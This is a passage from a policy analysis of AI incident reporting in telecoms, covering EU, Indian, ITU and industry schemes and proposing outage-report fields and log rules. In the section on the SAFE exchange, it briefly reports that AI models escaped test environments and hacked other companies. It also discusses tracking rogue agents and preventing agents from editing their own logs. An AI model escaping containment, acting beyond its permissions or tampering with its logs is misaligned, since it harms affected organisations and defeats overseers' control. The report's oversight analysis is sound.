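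| A cloud company | From the operator | Apparently none, because the cloud company is subject to NIS2 |

The cloud company's case is the most troubling. It could avoid an AI Act report because it has duties under NIS2, but those duties concern disruptions of its own services. If its agent disabled the operator's network while its cloud platform kept working, the cloud company might not have to report under either law. Only the operator would then report, and it might not know which version of the model had made the mistake.

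The Commission asked for views on this overlap when it published the draft guidance in September 2025 (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have issued a final version. It could close the gap by treating NIS2 as equivalent only when the AI's provider must itself report the same outage.

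Developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. This duty could apply if an agent ran on one of their models. But a disruption of critical infrastructure still counts as a serious incident only if it is irreversible, so the long outage would not qualify on that ground.

### The postponement to 2027 and 2028

Most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the AI Omnibus took effect on 27 July and postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems, and the National Law Review reports that these include AI used in critical infrastructure.

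The date is 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety rules, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. These products include radio equipment, so an AI safety component inside a base station might fall under the later date, while an agent controlling the same station from a data centre would fall under the earlier one.

Some agents could stay outside the rules for longer. Under the Act's grace period, most high-risk systems on the market before the relevant date become subject to its duties only after their design changes significantly. An operator that installed an agent in November 2027 could argue that routine updates to the agent's model were not significant. A supplier may update a model many times a year, so regulators will need to decide how much the agent's behaviour can change before the change counts as significant.

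The start date of Article 73's duty to report serious incidents is less certain. The article is in a different chapter from the main high-risk duties, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes that the Omnibus left the Act's general application date unchanged, except for provisions with their own dates. The duty may therefore have begun in August 2026. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and the EU postponed the rules that define them. A provider could reasonably argue that it has nothing to report until December 2027.

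### The short outage and the slow degradation

NIS2 may cover the short outage, which the US rules and Canada's final rules exclude because it lasts only 12 minutes. Under NIS2, an incident can be significant if it is "capable of causing" severe disruption, and without the rollback, the same change could have caused the long outage. ENISA's form has a field for consequences that an incident could have had. An operator might argue that the rollback was part of the system and made severe disruption unlikely, and a national threshold based on duration could support that view.

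The slow degradation is harder to fit into NIS2. The service remains available, and slower downloads would seldom cause "considerable" damage.

Under the AI Act, if model drift caused the degradation, the Commission's draft would probably treat the drift as a malfunction, because the draft's examples include significant drops in accuracy. A badly chosen speed target might not count as one, because the draft excludes unexpected errors by the people who use a system. In either case, slower connections are not among the harms that make an incident serious, and the radio controller is probably not high-risk anyway.

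| Event | Reportable under NIS2? | Reportable under the AI Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Long outage | Yes | No, unless it causes another listed harm, such as a death, and no exemption applies |
| Short outage | Possibly | No, with the same exceptions |
| Slow degradation | Probably not | No |

### One report or two

Companies already complain about the number of reports. If the long outage affected customers in three EU countries, the operator might have to file nine reports under NIS2, three in each country. An AI Act report to each country would raise the total to 12, and a loss of personal data would require more. DLA Piper (2025) also notes that the industry has criticized the AI Act's definition of a serious incident as vague, so a company might spend the first two days after an outage getting legal advice on whether it has to report.

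The Commission has proposed a single EU entry point for incident reports in a broader Digital Omnibus, separate from the one on AI. France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden opposed it in the Council of the EU's *Non-Paper on Single Entry point for incident notifications* (2026). They argued that companies trust their national response teams, and that a single store of reports from 27 countries would attract attackers. They proposed a website that would direct companies to the right national authority, and wanted governments to align deadlines, templates and definitions first.

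The templates are further along. In May 2026, the member states, the Commission and ENISA agreed on common forms for NIS2 reports, which the Commission plans to make mandatory (European Commission, *NIS2 Cooperation Group adopts common templates for incident reporting*, 2026). The forms will standardise the questions, but Ropes & Gray's *NIS2 and GDPR reporting templates* points out that companies will still have to use several national portals and submit multiple notifications.

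The Commission also proposed a Digital Networks Act in January 2026 to replace the telecom code. Incident reporting has already moved from the code to NIS2, so replacing the code would not by itself change what an operator must report about an agent.

The best argument for two regimes is that the agent's supplier may have evidence the operator lacks, such as records of how the model had changed. An AI authority could also notice that an agent sold to telecom operators and power companies had failed in both industries, which a telecom regulator might never learn.

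Those benefits would require only one report for most outages. NIS2 lets the Commission specify what a notification must contain, so the Commission could revise the mandatory template, without a new law, to include a question about automated changes. If the operator answered yes, the national authority could forward the report to its AI counterpart, which would then ask the supplier for the technical evidence. The supplier would have extra work only when its system was involved. For this to work after the long outage, though, the AI authority would need a right to that evidence even when the disruption was reversible.

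## India's standard for recording AI incidents in telecoms

India has no general AI law like the European Union's, but since April 2026 it has had an official standard for a database of AI incidents in telecoms. The standard does not by itself require anyone to report an incident. Indian operators' reporting duties still come mainly from cybersecurity and personal data rules, and an AI system can cause a serious failure without triggering those duties.

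### Reporting duties based on security

*Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (Agarwal and Nene, 2026) analyses the main Indian rules. Agarwal works at the government's Department of Telecommunications and Nene at the Defence Institute of Advanced Technology, but the paper gives their personal views.

| Rules | What an organisation must report |
|---|---|
| Telecom Cyber Security Rules, 2024 | A "security incident", meaning an event with a real or potential risk to telecom cybersecurity |
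| Critical Telecommunication Infrastructure Rules, 2024 | A security incident that affects infrastructure the government has designated as critical |
| CERT-In Rules, 2013 | Listed types of incident, such as unauthorised access or the compromise of a critical system |
| Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 | A personal data breach |

Both sets of 2024 rules impose a six-hour reporting deadline, a quarter of the time NIS2 allows for an early warning. CERT-In, the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team, handles cyber incidents in every sector.

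The CERT-In Rules define a "cyber incident" broadly enough to include an event that harms critical services by making a network unavailable. Agarwal and Nene accept that a complete outage caused by AI would fit this definition. But the rules define a "cyber security incident" more narrowly, as an event that violates a security policy, and their list of reportable incidents focuses on intrusions and attacks.

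An AI agent can make a serious mistake without violating any security policy. Suppose an operator authorises an agent to change routes and the agent chooses a bad one. The agent has valid access, no outsider is involved and no customer data leaks, so the operator could reasonably treat the event as an engineering failure and not report it.

Whether an incident is reportable could even depend on how the operator explains it. Amazon blamed the Kiro interruption on misconfigured access controls. An Indian operator that gave the same explanation would be describing a security weakness, which might be reportable. If it said that the agent had the right permissions but used them badly, it would have a better argument for not reporting.

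The data protection law is narrower still, because a breach must compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of personal data. It would apply if an agent deleted a subscriber database or exposed call records, but not if the agent merely sent traffic down a congested route.

### The three test events under the existing rules

| Event | Reportable as a security incident? | Reportable as a data breach? |
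|---|---|---|
| Long outage | Arguable | No, unless personal data was also compromised |
| Short outage | Arguable, on the same grounds | No, with the same exception |
| Slow degradation | Almost certainly not | No |

One could argue that the long outage should be reported because an agent able to disconnect 2 million users is a "potential risk" to the network's security, whatever its motive. Others could object that cybersecurity means protection from attackers. This dispute does not arise under UK law, where a security compromise does not have to involve an attacker.

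If the outage were reportable and the operator noticed it at noon, the report would be due by 6 PM, three hours after service returned. The definition of a security incident has no minimum duration or number of users, so by the same reasoning the 12-minute outage would also be reportable. The Indian rule is stricter than the American one in this respect, but only for events that count as security risks.

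In 2023, the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) separately told operators to report outages that affected a whole district for more than four hours. If that threshold still applies, the long outage would fall an hour short of it.

The slow degradation is the hardest case to classify as a security incident, because users stay connected and nobody has attacked anything. Agarwal and Nene use almost the same case, gradual deterioration caused by model drift, to show what the rules leave out. This gap is not unusual. *AI Regulation in Telecommunications* (Agarwal, Agarwal and Nene, 2025) compared laws in ten countries and found that telecom rules gave little attention to AI, although networks increasingly depended on it.

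### A definition of a telecom AI incident

Agarwal and Nene propose a new legal category to close the gap. Under their definition, a telecommunications AI incident is an event, circumstance or malfunction that involves AI in a telecom network or service and leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of four results:

- **Effects on service.** Telecom functions suffer disruption, degradation or manipulation.
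- **Misuse.** Someone or something gains unauthorised access to network resources or data, or alters or misuses them.
- **Flawed automation.** An automated process acquires a bias or vulnerability, or produces "unpredictable outcomes".
- **Harm.** People, property or the environment suffer.

The cause can be malicious or accidental. All three test events, including the slow degradation, would qualify under the first result because degraded service counts and there is no minimum size or duration. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, covers a disruption of critical infrastructure only if it is serious and irreversible.

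The paper gives 22 examples in three groups.

| Group | Number of examples | Typical cases |
|---|---|---|
| Neither a cybersecurity nor a data protection incident | 12 | AI worsens service in one region, misses a real hardware fault, or schedules a reboot at the busiest time of day |
| Cybersecurity incident | 5 | An attacker fools an AI intrusion detector or plants a compromised agent |
| Data protection incident | 5 | AI infers customers' habits without their consent, or a chatbot reveals private information |

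The first group is the reason for the proposal, since existing rules already cover much of the other two. It includes a failure regulators might easily overlook, in which AI sends repair crews to the wrong places first during an outage. Hospitals or other urgent users could then wait longer for service, even though the AI did not cause the outage.

The boundary between the groups is not always clear. Agarwal and Nene treat an anti-spam system that blocks legitimate messages as a problem of fairness and service quality, but they list an AI firewall that blocks legitimate traffic as a cybersecurity incident. Both systems make the same kind of mistake. If only the firewall's operator had to report within six hours, the deadline would depend on the type of product rather than the effect on users.

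### A radio model that passes its tests

Agarwal and Nene's best technical example is about beamforming, in which a base station concentrates its signal and steers it towards a user. An AI model can learn how to control the beams by training on measurements of earlier users. The example comes from the O-RAN Alliance, an industry group that works on open radio networks.

Engineers collect data in a sample square, but most of the users they measure are on one diagonal path across it. They train the model on part of the data and test it on the rest. The model passes because the test users are on the same path as the training users. In the live network, it provides worse service to people elsewhere in the square.

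To illustrate how large the error could be, suppose the model chooses a good beam 95% of the time for users near the path and 60% of the time for everyone else.

| Where the model is measured | Share of users near the path | Good beams overall |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers' test | 100% | 95% |
| Live network, users spread evenly | 10% | 63.5% |
| Live network, path is a busy main road | 80% | 88% |

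The engineers would need measurements from the whole square, with a separate score for each small area. A thousand more measurements from the diagonal would only make them more confident in the 95%. A live average could also mislead them, as Optus's national call totals did. If the path is a main road, an average of 88% might look like an ordinary difference between testing and real use, even though one in five users gets much worse service.

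Such errors may reflect past inequalities in investment. Agarwal and Nene cite Ericsson's warning that places with more past investment have better infrastructure and different usage data. A model trained mostly on data from those places may run networks well only there, and rural or poorer users may get slower service, though nobody intended this.

An operator can find model drift by comparing a model's performance with last month's. That comparison would not reveal the beam model's poor performance off the diagonal, which is present from the first day.

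Monitoring a model's input data might reveal the problem. In January 2026, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecoms, approved guidance on monitoring AI in networks. According to CADE's *ITU adopts standard for monitoring AI systems in telecom networks*, the guidance covers changes in a model's input data as well as its accuracy. If the operator compared the locations of live users with those in the training data, the difference would be obvious within hours. But the guidance is voluntary, and the comparison works only if the operator kept a record of where the training data came from.

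A legal definition cannot solve this detection problem. The biased beam model is clearly an AI incident under Agarwal and Nene's definition, but an operator might never notice it, and so could not report it, because it triggers no alarm, involves no faulty change and has no obvious starting time.

### The four gaps and the recommendations

Agarwal and Nene find four gaps in Indian law:

1. Telecom laws concentrate on cybersecurity and pay little attention to other risks from AI.
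2. The CERT-In and data protection rules cover AI failures only when they involve a security violation or a personal data breach.
3. Parliament and the government did not design these laws for the ways in which autonomous AI fails.
4. Existing reports help the authorities respond to an emergency, but do little to help the industry learn from a wider range of failures.

The lack of learning from incidents matters most in practice. A report filed within six hours can help the authorities contain an attack, but it will rarely explain why a model made a bad decision. Finding the cause may take weeks of work on logs and training data, so a useful system would also need a later report.

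The paper makes eight recommendations. The main one is to amend the rules under the Telecommunications Act, 2023 so that operators must report high-risk AI incidents. An existing body, such as TRAI or the Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC), the technical arm of the Department of Telecommunications, would collect the reports in an anonymised database. The body would also develop common categories and could penalise companies that failed to report.

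Operators would have to assess the risks of every AI application in their networks, at set intervals and before major upgrades. Those that reported in good faith could receive some protection from liability. The remaining proposals are to protect confidential information, add AI tests to India's certification of telecom equipment, and cooperate with other countries through the ITU.

Certification is probably the weakest of these ideas. A laboratory can test a model before a supplier sells it, but the beam model's error came from where engineers collected data. An operator could introduce the same bias by retraining a certified product on local data, and no test before sale can measure how far a model will drift over the next two years.

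The choice of agency is also difficult. Agarwal and Nene warn that a government department might lack expertise or have conflicts of interest, and they prefer a specialised technical body with some government oversight. TEC has the expertise but is part of the department. TRAI is more independent, but operators may be reluctant to confide in the regulator that judges their service. The same body would also promise confidentiality and impose penalties, so it would need to state clearly that it punishes concealment and not the mistake itself.

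### Does India need a separate category?

The most obvious weakness in the case for a new duty is that most of the 22 incidents are plausible scenarios, not documented events. Agarwal and Nene acknowledge that data on AI failures in Indian telecoms are scarce. They cite research on bias in network optimisation models and industry warnings about drift, but neither shows how often such failures have harmed Indian customers.

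A country with no duty to report AI failures in telecoms should expect few records of them. The main public databases of AI incidents depend on voluntary submissions or news stories, and journalists are unlikely to notice slower downloads in a single district. But records would also be scarce if such failures were rare. Agarwal and Nene suggest a pilot under the Telecommunications Act's provision for regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials of new rules or services. A year of reports from two or three operators would give a first estimate of how many incidents occur, and would cost much less than a national system.

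The words "unpredictable outcomes" are a more serious problem, because the definition covers such outcomes even when they hurt no one. Operators use AI partly because it finds settings that engineers would not have predicted. A controller that runs every 15 minutes completes 35,040 cycles a year. If 1% of those cycles produced a surprising result, that controller would generate about 350 incidents a year, even if every surprise improved the service.

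The best defence of Agarwal and Nene's definition is that it is broad so that no type of failure falls outside the law, while only high-risk incidents would have to be reported. That would keep most harmless surprises away from the regulator. But the paper leaves the risk levels to future regulations, and the levels it describes apply to AI systems, not to incidents. Reporting based on those levels could include a high-risk system's trivial mistakes and miss a low-risk system's failure that disconnects a city. A simpler repair would be to count a bias, vulnerability or unpredictable outcome only if it caused, or could realistically have caused, one of the other three results. The definition would still cover near misses but would exclude pleasant surprises.

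Critics could also argue that quality-of-service rules make a new category unnecessary. TRAI already sets performance benchmarks for operators. If speeds in a district fell below the required level, TRAI could act whether the cause was AI, a cheap antenna or a lack of fibre, and it wouldn't have to decide whether a piece of software counts as AI.

However, a benchmark that applies to a large area can miss a local failure. Suppose the 20,000 users in the slow degradation are 1% of the customers in the area that TRAI measures, and everyone starts with 100 megabits per second. Their 40% loss reduces the average only to 99.6. Even a benchmark for the district would miss the problem if it required only 50 megabits per second, because the affected users would still get 60.

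An operator also cannot tell from a missed benchmark alone what caused it. Agarwal and Nene argue that AI differs from older systems in its scale, its ability to change without instructions and how hard its decisions are to explain. An operator might fix the network in one district by resetting the controller and leave the same fault in 50 others. The two approaches therefore work best together. TRAI could measure performance in small areas and require an AI incident record only after a large, unexplained drop where AI controlled the network. This would detect more failures than a definition alone and produce far fewer reports than a duty to record every surprise.

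### What the April 2026 notification requires

TEC began work on a common format for AI incident records before the law required such records. In June 2025, Grover (2025), in *Incident reporting is coming soon to an AI platform near you*, described a draft and reported that the government wanted a database for managing AI risks to critical infrastructure. Digital Watch's *India unveils AI incident reporting guidelines for critical infrastructure* adds that the draft emphasised learning from incidents over penalising the people who reported them. Bansal (2025), in *India’s Telecom Regulator Introduces a Framework to Document AI Incidents*, reports that TEC had released the finished standard by late December.

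The standard, TEC 57090:2025, gives a schema (the structure of each record) and a taxonomy (a set of categories) for a database of AI incidents in telecoms and critical digital infrastructure. The government notified the standard under section 19 of the Telecommunications Act in an order dated 17 April 2026. The order took effect when the Gazette of India (2026) published it on 24 April.

The notification is very short and leaves most of an operator's questions about reporting unanswered. It lists two standards "for telecommunication equipment". One is for recording AI incidents, and the other is a test guide for microducts, the small tubes that hold fibre cables.

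| Question | What the notification provides |
|---|---|
| Must an operator report AI incidents? | No such duty |
| Is there a deadline or threshold? | None |
| Does it create a database? | No. It notifies a standard for one |
| Who runs the database? | It names nobody |
| Is there a penalty for not reporting? | None |

Notification makes TEC 57090:2025 an official standard under the Act, a status that voluntary industry documents lack. A later rule could require operators to file reports in this format, so regulators would not have to design a new one. Until then, the standard probably has little legal effect on operators, because the order refers to equipment standards, and a router cannot comply with a database format the way it can with a limit on electrical interference.

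As of early December 2026, the government does not appear to have opened a national database based on the standard or named anyone to run it. There are no public filings either. Operators may have adopted the format internally, but customers, researchers and rival operators could not tell. So all three test events could still go unrecorded despite the standard.

### The regulator's draft guidelines

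TRAI proposed a much stronger system on 30 October 2026. IANS's *TRAI releases draft guidelines on responsible use of AI in telecommunication networks* (2026) reports that the regulator wants to apply the national AI governance guidelines, which the government released in February, consistently across the telecom sector. Comments closed on 27 November, and TRAI has set no date for a decision.

The fullest public account of the draft standard is EconoTimes' *India’s TRAI Proposes AI Rules for Applicable Authorized Telecom Entities* (2026). Under the draft, operators would have to record and investigate every AI incident and report those of critical or high severity to TRAI. It also calls for a central database of AI incidents and a separate one for harm to users and how operators resolved it. It is unclear whether each operator would keep its own databases or the whole sector would share them.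 This matters because only a shared database would help one operator avoid repeating another's failure.

The draft would also constrain AI before an outage occurs, unlike the outage reporting rules in the United States and Canada. An operator's board, or an equivalent body, would approve a policy that classified each AI system as high, medium or low risk. A designated officer would approve each system before use, and the operator would have to validate it before deploying or modifying it. If a supplier's model update counted as a modification, the operator would have to validate the system again before accepting the update.

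Hindustan Times' *TRAI wants telcos to report serious AI failures to the regulator* (2026) reports that operators would be answerable for AI they buy from vendors as well as their own. TRAI would then know which company to question about a failure, though the proposal would not settle how an operator and a supplier such as Nokia or Ericsson divide the cost.

| Event | Likely treatment under the draft |
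|---|---|
| Long outage | Record, investigate and almost certainly report to TRAI |
| Short outage | Record and investigate. The duty to report depends on how TRAI grades severity |
| Slow degradation | Record and investigate once the operator detects it. A report seems less likely |

In each case, the report or record would exist because AI was involved, so the operator could not leave out the AI's role by writing "configuration error". This is a clear advantage over the other countries' outage forms. But the operator would first have to recognise that AI had contributed, which may be difficult if AI only wrote the faulty script.

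Reporting deadlines could help determine whether the system works, but TRAI has yet to specify them, according to Free Press Journal's *Human Oversight, Incident Reporting Mandatory*. A short first notice followed by a technical report would suit AI failures better than a single six-hour deadline.

The other is the definition of an incident, because operators would have to investigate every incident. According to Outlook Business' *AI, Telecom Infra Vital For Each Other*, TRAI's chairman, Anil Kumar Lahoti, has said that Indian operators' systems detect and block nearly 400 million calls or messages a day. If one in 10,000 of those decisions was wrong, the systems would make nearly 40,000 mistakes a day. Operators could not investigate each blocked call or message, but they could group similar errors and investigate when the error rate rose.

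Lahoti has also called for operators to log AI decisions, test models before deployment and ensure staff can quickly override a wrong decision, according to The Pioneer's *TRAI chief urges safeguards and oversight for telecom AI* (2026). Logs would be essential for investigating the slow degradation, so the final guidelines should specify how long operators must keep them. The guidelines' legal force also needs to be clear, because Business Standard's *Trai proposes AI governance framework, accountability rules for telcos* (2026) describes the reporting as mandatory, but TRAI calls the document "guidelines". The reporting duty might have little effect without a penalty.

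### India's proposal at the International Telecommunication Union

India is also trying to turn its approach into an international standard. In September 2025, it submitted *Proposal for a new work item* (ITU, 2025), which included initial text for a database format similar in purpose to TEC's. According to *Temporary Documents (WP1)* (ITU, 2025), the ITU group responsible for multimedia and cable television had produced a draft by mid-October.

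The proposal is narrower than the Indian standard. It covers AI in cable networks and in the devices their customers use, according to ITU's *Schema and Taxonomy for AI Incident Databases in Integrated Broadband Cable Networks*. It would give operators and regulators a machine-readable format for recording and exchanging incidents such as poor service, bias and faulty automatic repairs. It would not cover an AI controller in a mobile operator's radio network, so it would not apply to any of the three test events if they happened on a mobile network.

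The ITU had aimed to finish the draft Recommendation in July 2026. India submitted another revision in June, the Department of Telecommunications' *Proposed revision in draft new Recommendation ITU-T J.AIID-IBC* (2026). But the ITU's (2026) summary of the July meeting doesn't list the draft among the approved, advancing or abandoned texts, so work is probably continuing.

Agarwal is one of the draft's three editors, a vice-chair of the ITU group, and a co-author of the paper that recommends taking AI incident reporting to the ITU. The Indian and international formats therefore have a good chance of matching. But the same few people have made much of the published case for them, so operators' experience with real incidents would be a valuable independent test.

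Even a finished ITU Recommendation would normally be voluntary unless a country wrote it into its own rules. Its main use would be making records comparable. If an Indian and a Brazilian cable company bought the same faulty AI system, comparable records could help their regulators discover that the incidents were connected, provided both companies had to report and both regulators agreed to share what they received.

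## What an incident report would need to record about AI

After an AI agent disconnects customers, a regulator needs both an outage report, which describes what happened to the service, and an AI incident record, which describes what the AI system did. Operators already file outage reports, so the simplest reform is to add a few fields about automation to them.

Regulators can borrow from several existing designs, which differ in what they count as an incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition as of July 2025, and its own working definition includes near misses.

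### Four designs for recording AI incidents

The schema behind India's standard has 30 fields. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, reviewed two public databases and found that neither had a field for the AI system's version, the incident's severity or its cause. They added all three to their schema. Its categories include slower internet speeds, so the slow degradation would fit. But no field records what an agent had permission to do, whether anyone approved its change or which commands it issued. An operator would have to fit these details into a summary of up to 250 words.

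ETSI, a European telecom standards body, published its format for AI incident reports in March 2026. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 1* (2026) describes a decentralised way for separate databases to share records. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 2* (2026) defines the record, which has 30 fields, only eight of them required.

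One required field records how the AI system relates to the incident. The options include "direct cause", "contributing factor" and "failure to act", which would reveal far more than "configuration error". But "human error" is also an option, so Amazon could have given much the same answer about Kiro that it gave to the press.

ETSI's optional fields include the product's version and its level of autonomy. The autonomy field records the highest level the system can have, so an agent that waited for approval could have the same entry as one that acted alone. The date field has no clock time, so it could not show the order of events in a 12-minute outage. The format's machine-readable version also needs correcting, because it describes the field for supporting material as the name of the AI's developer.

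*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, recommends mandatory, voluntary and public reports, along with an independent agency to investigate significant incidents. A follow-up, *AI Incidents, Key Components for a Mandatory Reporting Regime* (Frase and Dixon, 2025), proposes that mandatory reports cover the type of incident, the harm, technical data, the people affected and the circumstances. These components apply to AI in every industry, so a telecom regulator would still have to decide which technical data to require from a network agent.

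The newest design is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which the Open Secure AI Alliance proposed in August 2026 after OpenAI and Anthropic models had escaped their test environments and hacked other companies. The alliance has more than 120 member organisations, including Nvidia and Cisco. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that members would preserve an agent's prompts, tool calls, identities, permissions and credentials. TinyFish's commentary *What the Evidence List Actually Defines* adds that the list includes human approvals.

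SAFE would therefore preserve the best evidence about the long outage, but it might not require a report. Its main triggers for reporting are unauthorised access to another organisation's system, a breach of confidential information, and continued probing of a live target after the operator suspects it is unauthorised. A route change by an agent with permission to make it would meet none of them. The operator might still be able to report it voluntarily, since SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) describes a channel for reporting agent misbehaviour and operational near misses.

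| Design | Most useful feature for a network failure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Schema behind India's standard | Names the version, developer and deployer, and covers slow service | No field for permissions, approval or commands |
| ETSI | Requires the AI's relationship to the incident | Most technical fields are optional |
| CSET | Combines mandatory reports with independent investigations | Not specific to networks |
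| SAFE | Preserves detailed evidence of an agent's actions | A harmful but authorised change might not count |

### Seven fields to add to an outage report

A regulator could combine the useful parts of these designs in seven fields.

| Field | What the operator would enter | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Part automation played | Whether software started the outage, approved the change, missed the problem or made it worse | "Configuration error" can be true whether a person or an agent made the change |
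| System, version and supplier | The product, the AI model inside it and the date of each one's last update | The regulator can connect failures at different operators |
| Permitted actions and approval | What the software could do, and whether a person approved this change or only its category | A careless approval and a bypassed approval need different remedies |
| Time-stamped action log | The data and instructions the software received, its commands and the responses | Investigators cannot rely on interviews to reconstruct an agent's actions |
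| Safeguards that failed | Tests, limits, alarms, reviews or rollbacks that did not work | Repairing a safeguard may prevent more outages than replacing the AI |
| Degradation as well as loss | How many users had worse service, how much worse and for how long | A count of disconnected users would omit the slow degradation |
| Other networks using the system | Operators known to run the same version | They can check their own networks before they fail |

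The first field should cover all automation, with a separate box for AI. If it covered only AI, an operator like Verizon would have to decide whether a conventional script written by an AI tool counts. It should also record whether software wrote or recommended the change, since an engineer can cause an outage by following an AI tool's bad advice.

Product and model versions need separate entries because a supplier can replace the model without changing the product's name or release number. The log's timestamps also need to come from synchronised clocks. In the AWS outage of October 2025, the fault depended on which of two programs acted first, so accurate records of each program's commands would not have explained the fault without reliable times.

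An agent's written explanation of its decision can help, but it may omit something that influenced the agent. The log is stronger evidence because it records the agent's commands and the routers' responses, which show what the agent did to the network.

In their first notice, operators could give provisional answers about the system, its role and other affected networks, or answer "not yet known". The other fields could wait for the final report, so that engineers would not have to stop restoring service to assemble a log.

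### The seven fields for the long outage

Suppose the long outage began at noon, when a routing agent changed the core network. The added fields might look like this, with invented details:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Part automation played | An AI agent chose and made the change. An automatic simulation approved it |
| System, version and supplier | Routing agent 4.2 from Supplier A, using a language model that Developer B had updated nine days earlier |
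| Permitted actions and approval | The agent could move traffic between core routers. Staff had approved that category of change in March, but nobody approved this one |
| Time-stamped action log | 11:55 AM: the simulation passes. 12:00 PM: the agent changes every core router. 12:04 PM: it orders a rollback, but its commands cannot reach the routers. 2:40 PM: engineers finish restoring the old settings on site. 3:00 PM: the last disconnected users regain service |
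| Safeguards that failed | The simulation omitted one type of router. No limit stopped the agent from changing every router at once. The rollback depended on the network that had failed |
| Degradation as well as loss | Besides the 2 million users who lost service, another 300,000 had slow data until 5 PM |
| Other networks using the system | Supplier A identifies six other operators that use release 4.2 |

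With these entries, the regulator could immediately warn the other six operators to stop the agent from changing every router at once and to test whether their rollbacks work without the core network.

The model update is a possible cause, but its timing alone proves little. Supplier A could run the recorded inputs through the old and new models, say 100 times each because their answers may vary. If the new model chose the harmful route 40 times and the old one never did, the update would be the likely cause. If both chose it equally often, the agent had probably been dangerous since March. This test requires the log and a saved copy of the old model.

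### Why regulators need the number of changes

Incident reports tell a regulator how many changes failed, but not how many succeeded. Regulators also need exposure data, meaning a measure of how much the software did and so how many opportunities it had to fail. An invented operator's figures for one year show why:

| Who made the change | Changes | Failures | Failures per 10,000 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
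| Automated system | 60,000 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Engineer | 20,000 | 4 | 2 |

The automated system and the engineers look about equally reliable by failure count, but the engineers' changes failed at four times the rate. If the operator doubled its automated changes the next year and the failure rate stayed the same, the automated system would cause six failures instead of three. A regulator with only the counts might think that automation had become more dangerous.

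Seven failures are too few for a firm conclusion, though. If the true failure rates were equal, the automated system would have three or fewer of the seven about 7% of the time. Pooling data from several operators would help, provided they all counted changes the same way.

The work may also differ in difficulty. Suppose the same failures divide like this:

| Type of change | Automated failures | Automated rate per 10,000 | Engineers' failures | Engineers' rate per 10,000 |
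|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 2 in 59,000 | 0.34 | 0 in 10,000 | 0 |
| Core network | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 4 in 10,000 | 4 |

The automated system has a higher failure rate than the engineers for both types of change, but it looked safer overall because it did mostly routine work. The numbers are too small to prove that engineers are better, but they show why regulators should ask for separate totals for each part of the network.

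A failure rate also doesn't measure the size of the outages. If the automated system's one core failure was the long outage, it caused 60 million lost user-minutes per 10,000 automated changes. If the engineers' four failures each caused 2 million lost user-minutes, their rate was 4 million per 10,000 changes.

Regulators would also have to define a "change". If one operator counted every command and another counted each batch of 1,000 commands as one change, the second operator's failure rate could look 1,000 times higher even if their software were equally reliable. For a controller that adjusts settings continuously, failures per million hours of base-station operation might be a better measure.

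An annual return could give the number of changes by network domain, the number that people approved individually and the number that the operator reversed. Operators could produce most of these totals automatically from their change records.

### Near misses

Aviation is the usual model for collecting reports of near misses such as the short outage. NASA runs a voluntary, confidential reporting system for aviation safety, which the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) cites as an example for AI. TinyFish's *Flight Recorders Without Immunity* says the system has received more than a million reports and gives three reasons people are willing to use it: NASA, rather than the aviation regulator, holds the data; NASA removes names before adding reports to its database; and people who report receive immunity from enforcement. The immunity does not cover accidents, crimes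 or deliberate violations.

SAFE has no comparable legal protection. An Nvidia executive told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" from companies, but that is weak evidence that they will report embarrassing failures once the system exists. When SAFE was proposed, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic belonged to the alliance, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

Voluntary reports are better for finding causes than for measuring how often failures happen. CSET found that healthcare's reliance on voluntary reporting left some incidents unrecorded and produced data that analysts could not compare. Suppose operators have 1,000 near misses a year and report 5% of them. If they become more willing to report and the share rises to 10%, reports double even though the networks are no less safe.

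Making reports mandatory for serious failures and voluntary for near misses would avoid relying on goodwill for the most important cases. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* describes a proposal that would divide AI reports this way and make them mandatory for disruptions of critical infrastructure. Telecom regulators could also add to the annual return an automatic count of rollbacks that began after customers had lost service. This would include events like the short outage without requiring a narrative for each.

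The voluntary scheme should exclude commands that a routine access control blocks, because an agent might generate hundreds of them a day. An event would qualify if it briefly affected customers, or if only the last remaining safeguard prevented a reportable outage.

### How long to keep the logs

Slow degradation, unlike a short outage, gives investigators no clear starting point. If an operator kept its logs for 90 days and discovered the degradation four months after it began, it would have lost the first month of evidence, which might include the adjustment or model update that started the problem.

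The EU's AI Act requires companies to keep logs under their control from high-risk systems for at least six months. In telecoms, a 13-month minimum for records of decisions and commands would be more useful because an operator could compare a controller's behaviour with the same month a year earlier. Ofcom's draft guidance already uses that period, but only for data on reported failures.

Storage for basic records should be manageable. Records of Verizon's 70 million automatic changes in 2025 would take up about 700 gigabytes at 10 kilobytes each, less than many laptops can hold. Full records of an AI agent's work might average a megabyte each, for a total of 70 terabytes, which is still modest for a national operator.

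Raw measurements from every base station would need much more storage space. Operators could keep them for 30 days and save a summary of what the controller received for each decision. After a reportable outage or a supplier's warning, they should suspend routine deletion of relevant data.

An agent should not be able to edit or delete its own log. Operators should also keep a copy they can reach when the core network fails, because Rogers' engineers spent hours without the router logs they needed.

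### Monitoring for model drift

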